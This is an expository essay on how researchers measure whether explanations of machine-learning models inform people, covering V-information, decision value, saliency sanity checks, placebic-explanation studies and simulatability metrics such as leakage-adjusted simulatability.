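It is unrealistic to expect an explanation to give its reader certainty, or to assume that the reader has unlimited ability to draw conclusions from it. The weights of a neural network determine all its outputs, so a list of the weights would be fully informative to such a reader, but a user like Alice could do nothing with it.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Its example is an army that intercepts encrypted messages. The messages are useless to anyone without unlimited computing power, yet by standard information theory they contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with that power could decrypt them.

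The measure starts from a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. Suppose she wants to predict Y after seeing X. A rule *q* gives a probability, q[x](y), to the outcome that actually occurs. Her remaining uncertainty, the V-entropy, is what she is left with under the best rule available to her:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log q[x](y) that any rule in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

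H_V(Y) is the same quantity when she sees nothing. The difference is the *V-information*, the information about Y that she can extract from X.

For example, let Y be the folder that Alice's program picks for a new message, and suppose it picks "project" and "sports" equally often. Without an explanation, the best she can do is give each folder a probability of 50%, so her uncertainty is −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit. Now suppose the best she can do with an explanation is name a folder with 80% confidence, and she is right 80% of the time. Her uncertainty is then 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits, so the explanation has given her 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of usable information.

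If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, and processing cannot increase it. With a limited V, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. People hope explanations will do the same. A program computes the explanation from the model and the input, so someone with both and unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it, but a person without that power might. Because V-information averages over many cases, it also counts conclusions that are only probable.

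Choosing V is difficult because nobody can list the rules that Alice is able to apply. Researchers can test people directly, by comparing how well they predict a model's outputs with and without explanations (the simulatability gain), or they can train another model to make the predictions in the person's place.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use trained models to score written explanations. One of their questions is where mushrooms can stay fresh, and the answer is a refrigerator. An empty explanation would be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", which only combines the question with the answer. They call this the vacuous baseline, *b*. One trained model, g′, predicts the answer from the baseline alone, and another, *g*, predicts it from the baseline together with the explanation *r*. The score for an answer *y* is

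REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

A REV score of zero means the explanation adds nothing to the baseline, and a negative score means it counts against the answer. REV gave low scores to empty explanations. Two older measures gave them high scores, because any sentence that contains the answer makes the answer easy to predict.

*RORA* (2024) identifies a weakness in this approach. The baseline also contains the answer, so it leaves almost no uncertainty for even a good explanation to reduce.

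REV also measures information about the answer, and that information may have nothing to do with the model. An explanation that cold slows decay would be new and relevant, but it would be just as true if the model had picked "refrigerator" for some other reason.

### Information that changes a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The doctor should therefore order the biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%.

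The value of a piece of information is how much it raises an ideal decision-maker's average score, compared with having to treat all patients alike. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each combination of patient data, model prediction and disease occurs. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds no value for this decision-maker, because the program computes it from the patient's data and the prediction, which the decision-maker already has and uses perfectly.

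This doesn't contradict the finding that a slope can be informative about a linear model, because the two results concern different unknowns. Günther and colleagues treat the model as unknown, whereas Guo and colleagues assume an ideal decision-maker who already knows how the predictions relate to the data and the disease, and is uncertain only about the patient.

Explanations can therefore improve such decisions only by helping people make better use of the information they already have. A doctor might find a list of important features easier to work with than an X-ray, for instance, or the list might help the doctor judge whether the prediction is right. Someone who didn't know how the features relate to the disease would have no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation, unless the explanation stated how likely the prediction was to be correct.

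Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities that researchers can estimate:

| Quantity | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Theoretical value | An ideal decision-maker with the case data, and one who has to treat all cases alike |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal decision-maker with the case data, and one who sees only what people decided without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | Real people with the explanation, and real people without it |

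The theoretical value is the amount that can be gained on a task, whatever the explanation. For the biopsy decision, it was estimated from hospital records at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score possible without looking at the patient. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain people have not already achieved by themselves.

The researchers used these quantities to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that were important to a model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. They already used most of the information in the explanations, and none of the explanations clearly improved their accuracy.

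In another condition of the hotel review experiment, the program highlighted words at random, which raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlighting contains no information about the model, so an explanation can help people decide better even when it is empty. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. The estimated gains from real highlighting (7 to 13 points) and random highlighting (3 to 10 points) overlap, so most of the benefit of real highlighting may have had nothing to do with the model.

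An explanation can also be informative but have no value for a decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) draws on a result from economics that information is worthless if the same action is best before and after a person learns it. If an explanation raises a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease from 10% to 30%, and a biopsy is warranted only at a higher probability, the doctor has learned something but should still not order one.

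Alice, for example, might be deciding whether to correct the model. In Guo and colleagues' description of debugging, the possible actions are the corrected models, and the score is the chosen model's accuracy on new data. By this standard, an explanation has no value if it changes what she believes about the model but not her correction. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies this idea to designing explanations, and argues that they should show what a signal reveals about the real outcome as well as about the model's prediction.

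### Scrambling the model

Random highlighting ignores the model by design, but some widely used methods unintentionally come close to ignoring it too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones and comparing the attributions before and after. Adebayo's group used the same idea in their later experiment with damaged weights.

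One version of the test randomised the network's layers one after another, from the top down, until none of the training was left. Another randomised a single layer and left the rest intact. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly changed, and neither did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Their pictures, too, resembled the output of an edge detector.

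The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the attribution maps. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after they randomised much of the network. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each part of the image counted for or against the prediction, had almost no relation to the original signs. Integrated gradients multiplies a kind of averaged gradient by the input, so the bird's shape shows through whatever the network has learned. Someone who judged the map by eye could easily have accepted it as an explanation of the trained model.

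A companion test scrambles the training labels instead. The network has to memorise the random labels, so it learns no real connection between the pictures and their classes. Here too, guided backpropagation highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Developers can run these tests easily, but passing them does little to show that an explanation is informative. An explanation that just repeats the prediction would pass, because scrambling the network changes its predictions. Plain gradients also pass, though Günther and colleagues showed that they can be uninformative. The tests detect explanations that ignore the model, which are only the most extreme kind of empty explanation.

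Failing a sanity check may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, the attributions for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. With these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and the attributions for random networks looked clearly different.

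Researchers have since applied the check to language models. In a common method, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split a language model's internal state into many features, then have another language model describe each feature in words. A standard score measures how well the descriptions predict where in a text the features occur. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared these scores for trained language models and models with random weights, and found them similar. A description can therefore score well even when the language model has learned nothing.

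## Why do people accept explanations that contain no information?

Readers may be satisfied with an explanation even when researchers can show that it would be the same for any model. Psychologists saw something similar in conversations between strangers at a photocopier, long before anyone wrote explanations for machine-learning systems. The term "placebic" comes from that experiment.

### "Because I have to make copies"

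Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suspected that people often respond to what others say without attending to its meaning. In a university library in New York, an experimenter waited until someone was about to put money in the copying machine, then asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more.

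Some of the 120 people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a placebic one, "because I have to make copies". The placebic reason adds nothing, since anyone who asks to use a copying machine has to make copies. It should have worked no better than giving no reason if people listened to the meaning, but as well as the real reason if they had a habit of granting favours that come with any reason.

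| Agreed to let the experimenter go first | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For small favours, the placebic reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, it made no difference, and the real reason's advantage could be due to chance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script, in which they agree to a favour if it comes with a reason, and start to listen only when agreeing takes some effort. The researchers called the scripted behaviour mindless.

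Langer and colleagues also posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. Some cover letters had what the researchers considered a normal form, either a signed request or an unsigned demand. The others had an unsigned request or a signed demand. Doctors returned 55% of the surveys with normal letters and 32% of the others, which fits the idea of a script. People from the directory returned 20% of the surveys with normal letters and 37% of the others. After seeing these results, the researchers suggested that office workers are used to a different kind of letter.

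### Doubts about the copier study

The famous result rests on a difference of five people, 14 of 15 against 9 of 15. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this gap of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so it is barely statistically significant. With small and large favours combined, the placebic reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The evidence that placebic reasons work better for small favours than for large ones is also weak, since the difference between the two effects is 33 points with a standard error of 19. Gelman adds that a small, noisy study offers many possible comparisons, some of which will look significant by luck, although Langer and colleagues did present this comparison as planned.

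Gelman also objects to how the study has been retold. The meaningless reason persuaded people as well as the valid one only when the favour was small, but a recent business book leaves out that condition. Three quarters of those who heard the meaningless reason for a large favour refused, yet the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation.

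Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested people at copying machines again and did not replicate the original result. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". Both sentences have the form of a reason, so people must have paid attention to the meaning. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because someone might notice that a reason is selfish but fail to notice when a reason contains no information. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one in the business book.

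A later trial with text messages also found no effect. According to the consultancy Irrational Labs, Heino and colleagues (2018) reminded teenagers every morning to wear a motion sensor and began some of the reminders with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The teenagers wore the sensor for about 75 hours that week whether or not the reminders gave a reason. Langer and colleagues might have predicted this, because wearing a sensor all week is not a small favour.

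### A salad for someone who dislikes salad

Eiband and colleagues tried the copier experiment with a diet app. The app gave no explanations to ten people, placebic explanations to another ten, and real explanations to a third group of ten. Each person had to plan meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose four to six kilograms in three months. Salad was her least favourite food, and she preferred to avoid it if that did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

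The placebic version requested her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real version explained that the algorithm used them to calculate numbers such as her body mass index and minimum calorie intake, then built the plan from these. Both versions stated that the recommended meal would give the best result. The placebic version's only reason was that the algorithm had calculated this, while the real version explained that the algorithm had calculated calories and nutritional values from her details, and also gave the system's certainty.

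| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On six of the eight questions about trust and understanding, the placebic and real groups had the same median rating. Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. Everyone who received no explanation rejected the salad because the mother disliked it. The four people who chose it after reading placebic text said they wanted the best result for her and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. The four who chose it in the real group mentioned the system's high certainty.

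The groups were small, all the participants had a background in IT, and the researchers did not test the results statistically. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups were going to choose the salad whatever they read, the probability that all four would land in the same group is about 9%, so the difference could be due to chance.

The empty explanations also included a promise, "You will reach the best result with the recommendation," and only the reason that followed it carried no information. People who got no explanation presumably never saw the promise, so the promise alone may have persuaded the others. The real explanations were not very informative either, which may be part of why the two kinds got similar ratings. The researchers had scripted the recommendations in advance, so the real explanations described an algorithm that did not exist, and nobody could have used them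 to work out what the app would recommend to a different person.

### Learning chess from "the most advantageous" move

The explanations differed much more clearly in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). Online workers practised chess puzzles about two tactics, forks (attacking two pieces at once) and pins (attacking a piece that shields a more valuable one). When they made a mistake, an assistant recommended the right move. One group also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another read a reusable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The workers then took a test without help.

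The score for a puzzle rewarded both accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds, for example, gives 1/√60 = 0.129.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

On the test, the group with informative explanations did significantly better than the placebic group. An average of 0.102 corresponds to taking 48 seconds over those two moves instead of 30. The placebic group had done best in practice, significantly better than people without explanations, but its performance then fell by 21%. Shymanski and colleagues think the empty explanations gave people confidence in the assistant and in themselves, but they did not measure confidence during the puzzles.

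Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although the researchers had expected both kinds of explanation to please people more than none. People who got informative explanations did not rate them as more helpful than people who got placebic ones did. The researchers suspect that the explanations were annoying, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The test results also depend on a strict filter, since the researchers discarded 163 of 371 attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, and only 70 people remained.

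Their larger study, of pension decisions by 189 people, had similar results. The ages people chose were wrong by an average of 3.05 years after placebic explanations, 2.87 after no explanations and 2.52 after informative ones. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with their practice (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32), whichever kind they had read. This suggests that satisfaction ratings reflected how well people did, and those who did well may simply have given the explanations some of the credit. In both studies the explanations were about chess or pensions, not a model's faults, so applying the results to debugging is an inference.

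### Readers who were not taken in

Explanations without information do not always raise trust. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, tested 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. One group got a real explanation, which gave the number of attempts a pupil would probably need and a chart of how many similar pupils had needed. A second group got a placebic explanation, "this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". A third group got no explanation.

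Pupils with real explanations rated the site as more competent and more transparent than the other two groups. The placebic group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of pupils without explanations, and its median ratings for the site's competence and integrity were the lowest of the three. Several pupils noticed that the placebic text explained nothing. One complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm", though another considered the same sentence reason enough to trust it. Two pupils who had received no explanation believed they had.

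However, pupils given placebic text accepted significantly more of the recommended exercises than pupils given none, much as the diet app's users had accepted the salad. Placebic text may therefore influence people even if they do not report more trust. The study had 12 or 13 pupils in each group and made many comparisons, so this finding also needs a larger study.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite combination. In the experiment, 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The AI was fake, and its predictions were right exactly half the time. Half the participants also read what the researchers call bogus explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These explanations were specific and plausible but had nothing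 to do with how the predictions were made.

Seven people who saw bogus explanations changed an answer to match the AI, compared with ten who did not see them. Those who read the explanations were more doubtful that the AI could pick the next winner, yet they rated it slightly higher on a trust questionnaire (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the questionnaire. Most participants kept their first answers, perhaps because they had already committed to them.

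Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and no participant remarked on this, although they all knew that the AI had only the lyrics, title, artist and country. People who fail to notice this would probably also miss an invented reason for filing Bob's note under "project". But the experiment had no group with genuine explanations, so it can't show whether people can tell them from invented ones.

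### Why an empty reason can work

The simplest account is that people don't read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people online to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one explanation, they hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

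These people were not careless about the task. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% once they saw the suggestions, and the quick ones did no worse than the slow ones. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the answer everyone had already given. People generally made their final decision in about half the time when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This resembles the pattern at the copying machine, where people seemed to weigh the reason only when they had something to lose. It would also explain how Alice could fail to notice an empty reason for a correctly filed message.

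Even people who do read an explanation may judge it by its surface. Psychologists who study persuasion have proposed that people with little motivation to check an argument rely on cues such as fluency. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect using two language models in place of human readers. The models estimated how wrong a forecast of a household's electricity use was. With no written explanation, their accuracy was 45% and their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5. These figures were 48% and 3.95 with the explanation for that week, and 46% and 3.90 with one written for a different week. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. The differences are small, and the one for the mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance. A language model's confidence is also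 at best an analogy for a person's.

Giving a reason is also a courtesy, and a willingness to explain may make a speaker seem more credible whatever the reason is. This should matter less for software. In two studies that Shymanski and colleagues review, placebic explanations helped only when people thought a human, rather than a machine, had made the decision. In one study they raised trust, and in the other they reduced the suspicion that a moderator was biased.

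People may also accept a name as an explanation if they believe others understand it. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it makes people sleep. Hemmatian and Sloman (2018), in *Community Appeal*, found that people judged such circular labels to be better explanations when a community commonly used the label, even though it gave them no further information. "The algorithm" may work the same way. Alice has no idea how the algorithm sorts her mail, but she knows somebody does, so she may take the word as a sign that a proper reason exists. None of the experiments with software tested this directly.

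People also overestimate how well they understand things. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially those without expertise, felt that they understood a system after seeing explanations of only a few predictions. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test that required them to use it. The eight people who felt they had understood the diet app took no such test.

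Finally, people may feel better about a system because they expect to. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people received buttons that supposedly controlled their social media content. Although the buttons gave them no real control, they felt more in control and trusted the system more. This is as much of a concern for explanatory debugging as empty text, since a user might be equally pleased with a draggable bar that changed nothing.

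### The placebic control group

Most experiments on explanations compare people who receive them with people who do not. The two groups differ in two ways, because one has both the information and the experience of being given a reason. A third group with placebic text makes it possible to separate these:

real − none = (real − placebic) + (placebic − none)

The first bracket is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of the form. For the salad, the total effect was four people, or (4 − 4) + (4 − 0). Without the placebic group, researchers would have attributed this effect to the content, although in this small sample it came entirely from the form. In the chess test, the total effect was 0.129 − 0.110 = 0.019, made up of 0.027 for the content and −0.008 for the form. Here the comparison with no explanation understates the effect of the content.

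*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) had no such group. Its 218 participants evaluated six job applicants with the help of a system that scored three of them 40% too low. People who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw none, so the explanations did harm. But it is unclear whether the particular reasons persuaded people or whether any text would have done so, and a designer would need to know this to fix the problem.

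Placebic control groups are still rare. The 2022 review of placebo effects found 27 relevant publications in a large computing library, and only four of them compared a sham system with a working one.

The placebic text should resemble the real text in everything but content, including its length and how much it interrupts people. This matters because, in the chess study, the blurred screen slowed down both groups that got explanations but not the group that got none. Researchers also need to keep the group with no explanation, because if the empty text irritates readers, as it did some of the maths pupils, a real explanation will look better by comparison even if it didn't help.

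Researchers must also decide what counts as an empty explanation. A tautology is true but adds nothing, whereas an explanation borrowed from another case, like the one Lukassen and colleagues used, is specific and wrong, so an attentive reader could notice the error. Shymanski and colleagues would not use false or random explanations as a baseline.

It also helps to vary the model's accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes a design that combines three detectors of offensive tweets, which are right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, with faithful explanations, unfaithful explanations or none. If an explanation raised trust equally in all three detectors, it would not be helping people judge which one to rely on.

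### Is placeholder text harmless?

Eiband and colleagues suggest that a program could show new users placebic explanations until it has enough data to give real reasons. The chess study similarly describes placebic text as suited to people who only want some reassurance and have no use for technical detail. Such text seems harmless if it makes people comfortable and they have nothing to decide.

Ooge and colleagues advise against placebic text because the pupils who saw it gave the lowest ratings for the site's integrity, though that difference may have been due to chance. The text's effect on what people do is a better reason for caution. More pupils accepted the recommended exercises, which took little effort, but some users of the diet app also went against the one preference the mother had stated. Eiband and colleagues worry that companies could use placebic text to deceive people.

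Reassurance has a further drawback when the user is supposed to correct the model. Alice looks for a fault only if something strikes her as odd, and a sentence that makes a wrong folder seem justified gives her less reason to look. Her program could instead display a note that it has been trained on too few of her messages to give a reason. That would be true, and it would also show her that labelling a few more might help.

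## How do researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict a model?

People can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with an informative one, so their ratings are a poor measure of what they have learned about the model. Researchers can test this more directly by asking people what the model will do and checking their answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two such tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

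In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Alice might read a new message from Bob and say which folder the program will choose. She should name the folder she expects the program to choose, even if she thinks it is the wrong one.

In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person then says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Alice, for example, might say what would move Bob's note into "sports". Later researchers have mostly changed the input themselves and asked the person to predict the new output, such as where the note would go if Carol had sent it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, preferred this version because it is easier to run on a large scale than one in which people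 have to invent the changes.

### Four ways to get a misleading score

Hase and Bansal found that no earlier simulation test had isolated the effect of the explanations. They designed their own tests to avoid four faults.

An explanation may give away the output that people are asked to predict. LIME's output includes an estimate of the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees it next to a message can tell which folder the model will choose without understanding why. In three earlier studies, people predicted outputs for the same inputs whose explanations they were reading. Hase and Bansal explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, people see an explanation for only the original input and predict the output for a changed version of it.

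People may also guess the true label instead of the model's output. If a classifier of film reviews is right 90% of the time, someone who can always tell a good review from a bad one will match its output 90% of the time without knowing anything about the classifier. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong about half of them, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Guessing the true label on these inputs scores about 50%. In the counterfactual test, half the changed inputs kept their original prediction, so always repeating that prediction also scores 50%. This balancing shows people far more mistakes than they would see in normal use, so their scores don't show how well they would predict the model there.

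A third fault is omitting a comparison group that sees the same examples without explanations. Someone who studies 16 messages with their folders and explanations, then correctly predicts the folders for 70% of new messages, might have done just as well after seeing only the messages and folders.

A test may let people skip hard inputs, as an earlier test of the Anchors method did. This favours explanations that rarely apply. Suppose a rule covers 5 of 20 messages and people get those 5 right. If they skip the rest, their accuracy is 100%. If they have to guess the other 15 and get half right on average, their average accuracy is 62.5%. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every input.

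### Before and after the explanations

The forward test had four phases. People studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. The counterfactual test consisted only of two rounds of prediction, the first without explanations of the original outputs and the second with them.

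The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, some of whom took part twice. Each method's estimated effect was uncertain by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points either way, so the tests could detect only large effects, and they found few. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, so a low score in the forward test can reflect forgetting as well as a poor explanation.

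Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. But all participants saw the same examples and questions twice, and no group went through the second round without explanations, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the results. Giving one group placebic explanations, which carry no usable information, in the second round would have controlled for this.

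### Measuring the gain

The simplest measure is the *simulatability gain*:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 75% of outputs correctly without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 5 percentage points, or 0.05. Someone who starts at 75% can gain at most 25 points, while someone who starts at 50% can gain 50. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest possible improvement:

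normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 0.20 |

A normalised gain of 0.20 means that the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. A negative value means that they misled people. The last row shows a weakness of the measure, which is that when people already do well, a rise of a single point, which could easily be chance, gives the same gain as a rise from 75% to 80%.

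A score of 1 may also be impossible, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If it answers "yes" 80% of the time, even an observer who knows this can be right only 80% of the time. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer their questions repeatedly and calculated that the highest normalised gain anyone could achieve was 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other.

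Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use a measure without a baseline. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would infer that it will also say penguins can fly. *Simulation precision* is the share of such inferences that turn out to be right:

precision = correct inferences / changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer

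To check that this measure can detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%. However, precision doesn't show how many answers people would have predicted correctly without the explanation. It also leaves out every question that the explanation doesn't settle, which was more than 40% of the factual questions they generated. A separate score for *generality* measures how varied the remaining questions are:

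generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the remaining questions

### Adjusting for leaked answers

Written explanations often contain the answer. One model was asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It chose "exhaustion" and gave the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." A reader can predict the model's answer from this sentence, whether or not it reflects the model's reasons.

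Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, do not consider such leakage a fault in itself. They estimate that people's own explanations leak the answer in 85% of cases on one set of questions and 97% on another. But they wanted a score that leakage would not dominate. They class an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two results:

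LAS₀ = average of (correct with − correct without) over non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average of (correct with − correct without) over leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here "correct" is 1 if the observer, who always sees the question, predicts the output and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Correct without | Correct with | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
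| Leaking | 90 | 60 | 87 | 0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 92 | 0.26 |

The ordinary gain is 0.26, but the adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10, because the explanations that didn't leak were slightly misleading. The adjustment only reduces the reward for leaking, since explanations that give away the answer still determine half the score. When 97% of explanations leak, the other half depends on the remaining 3%.

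Counterfactual tests largely avoid this problem, because the answer to the original question is not necessarily the answer to the changed one. But an explanation can still help for reasons that have little to do with the model. For example, it may supply facts about the subject. One control is to swap in an explanation from a different model. Mayne and colleagues did this with models that had given the same answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. In both studies most of the gain remained, so only a smaller part can have come from information specific to the model.

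### Choosing what to change

The result of a counterfactual test depends on how the researchers change the inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared seven ways of changing yes/no questions. When only a quantity changed, as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", people correctly predicted 82% of a language model's answers without seeing explanations. Explanations can improve these predictions only a little, and some participants remarked that the explanation merely agreed with what they had already guessed. Accuracy without explanations was only 36% when the new question overturned an assumption, for example by replacing the king of France with a president.

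A change can also be too small because it alters only one feature. Suppose a note contains both Bob's name and the word "schedule", and either is enough for the model to send it to "project". Changing only one never moves the note, so only a version that changes both can test whether an explanation has conveyed that either is enough. Mayne and colleagues object that most earlier tests changed one thing at a time and so missed how a model combines features.

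Automatic changes to inputs are often unrealistic. Hase and Bansal's program turned "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model's prediction changed from positive to negative. No reviewer would write the second sentence, and it is hard to say what prediction anyone should have expected. Hase and Bansal defend such inputs by arguing that the model will respond to them somehow, and they wanted to test all of its behaviour. That is a good reason for a developer, but Alice only needs to predict what happens to messages people might send her.

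If the changed question differs too much from the original, the test measures general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues told people to fill such gaps with their own common sense, because finding out what the model treats as true for each question would take too long. An explanation can therefore score poorly when the model follows it consistently but gets a fact wrong.

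Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial changes by using real records from tables. For a patient with a suspected heart condition, they look for another patient in the same data who differs in at most two features, such as age group and cholesterol level. When they allowed up to five differences, the normalised gain was smaller, as expected if an explanation mainly describes how the model treats similar cases. The method is harder to apply to Alice's mail, because two messages rarely differ in just two identifiable ways.

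### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow. Hase and colleagues had to make 1,800 predictions themselves to check less than 1% of their data. They trained a language model to make the rest, and many later studies have done the same or used a ready-made one. This let Mayne and colleagues test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. The results indicate what helps people only if language models and people learn similar things from an explanation.

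The evidence is mixed on how closely language models match people in these tests. When Hase and colleagues compared their own predictions with their language model's, the correlation was 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked the answer but only 0.29 for whether it helped. Chen and colleagues found closer agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On factual questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between one person and another. On a task about which of two replies readers would prefer, the two figures were again similar but low, at 0.30 and 0.27.

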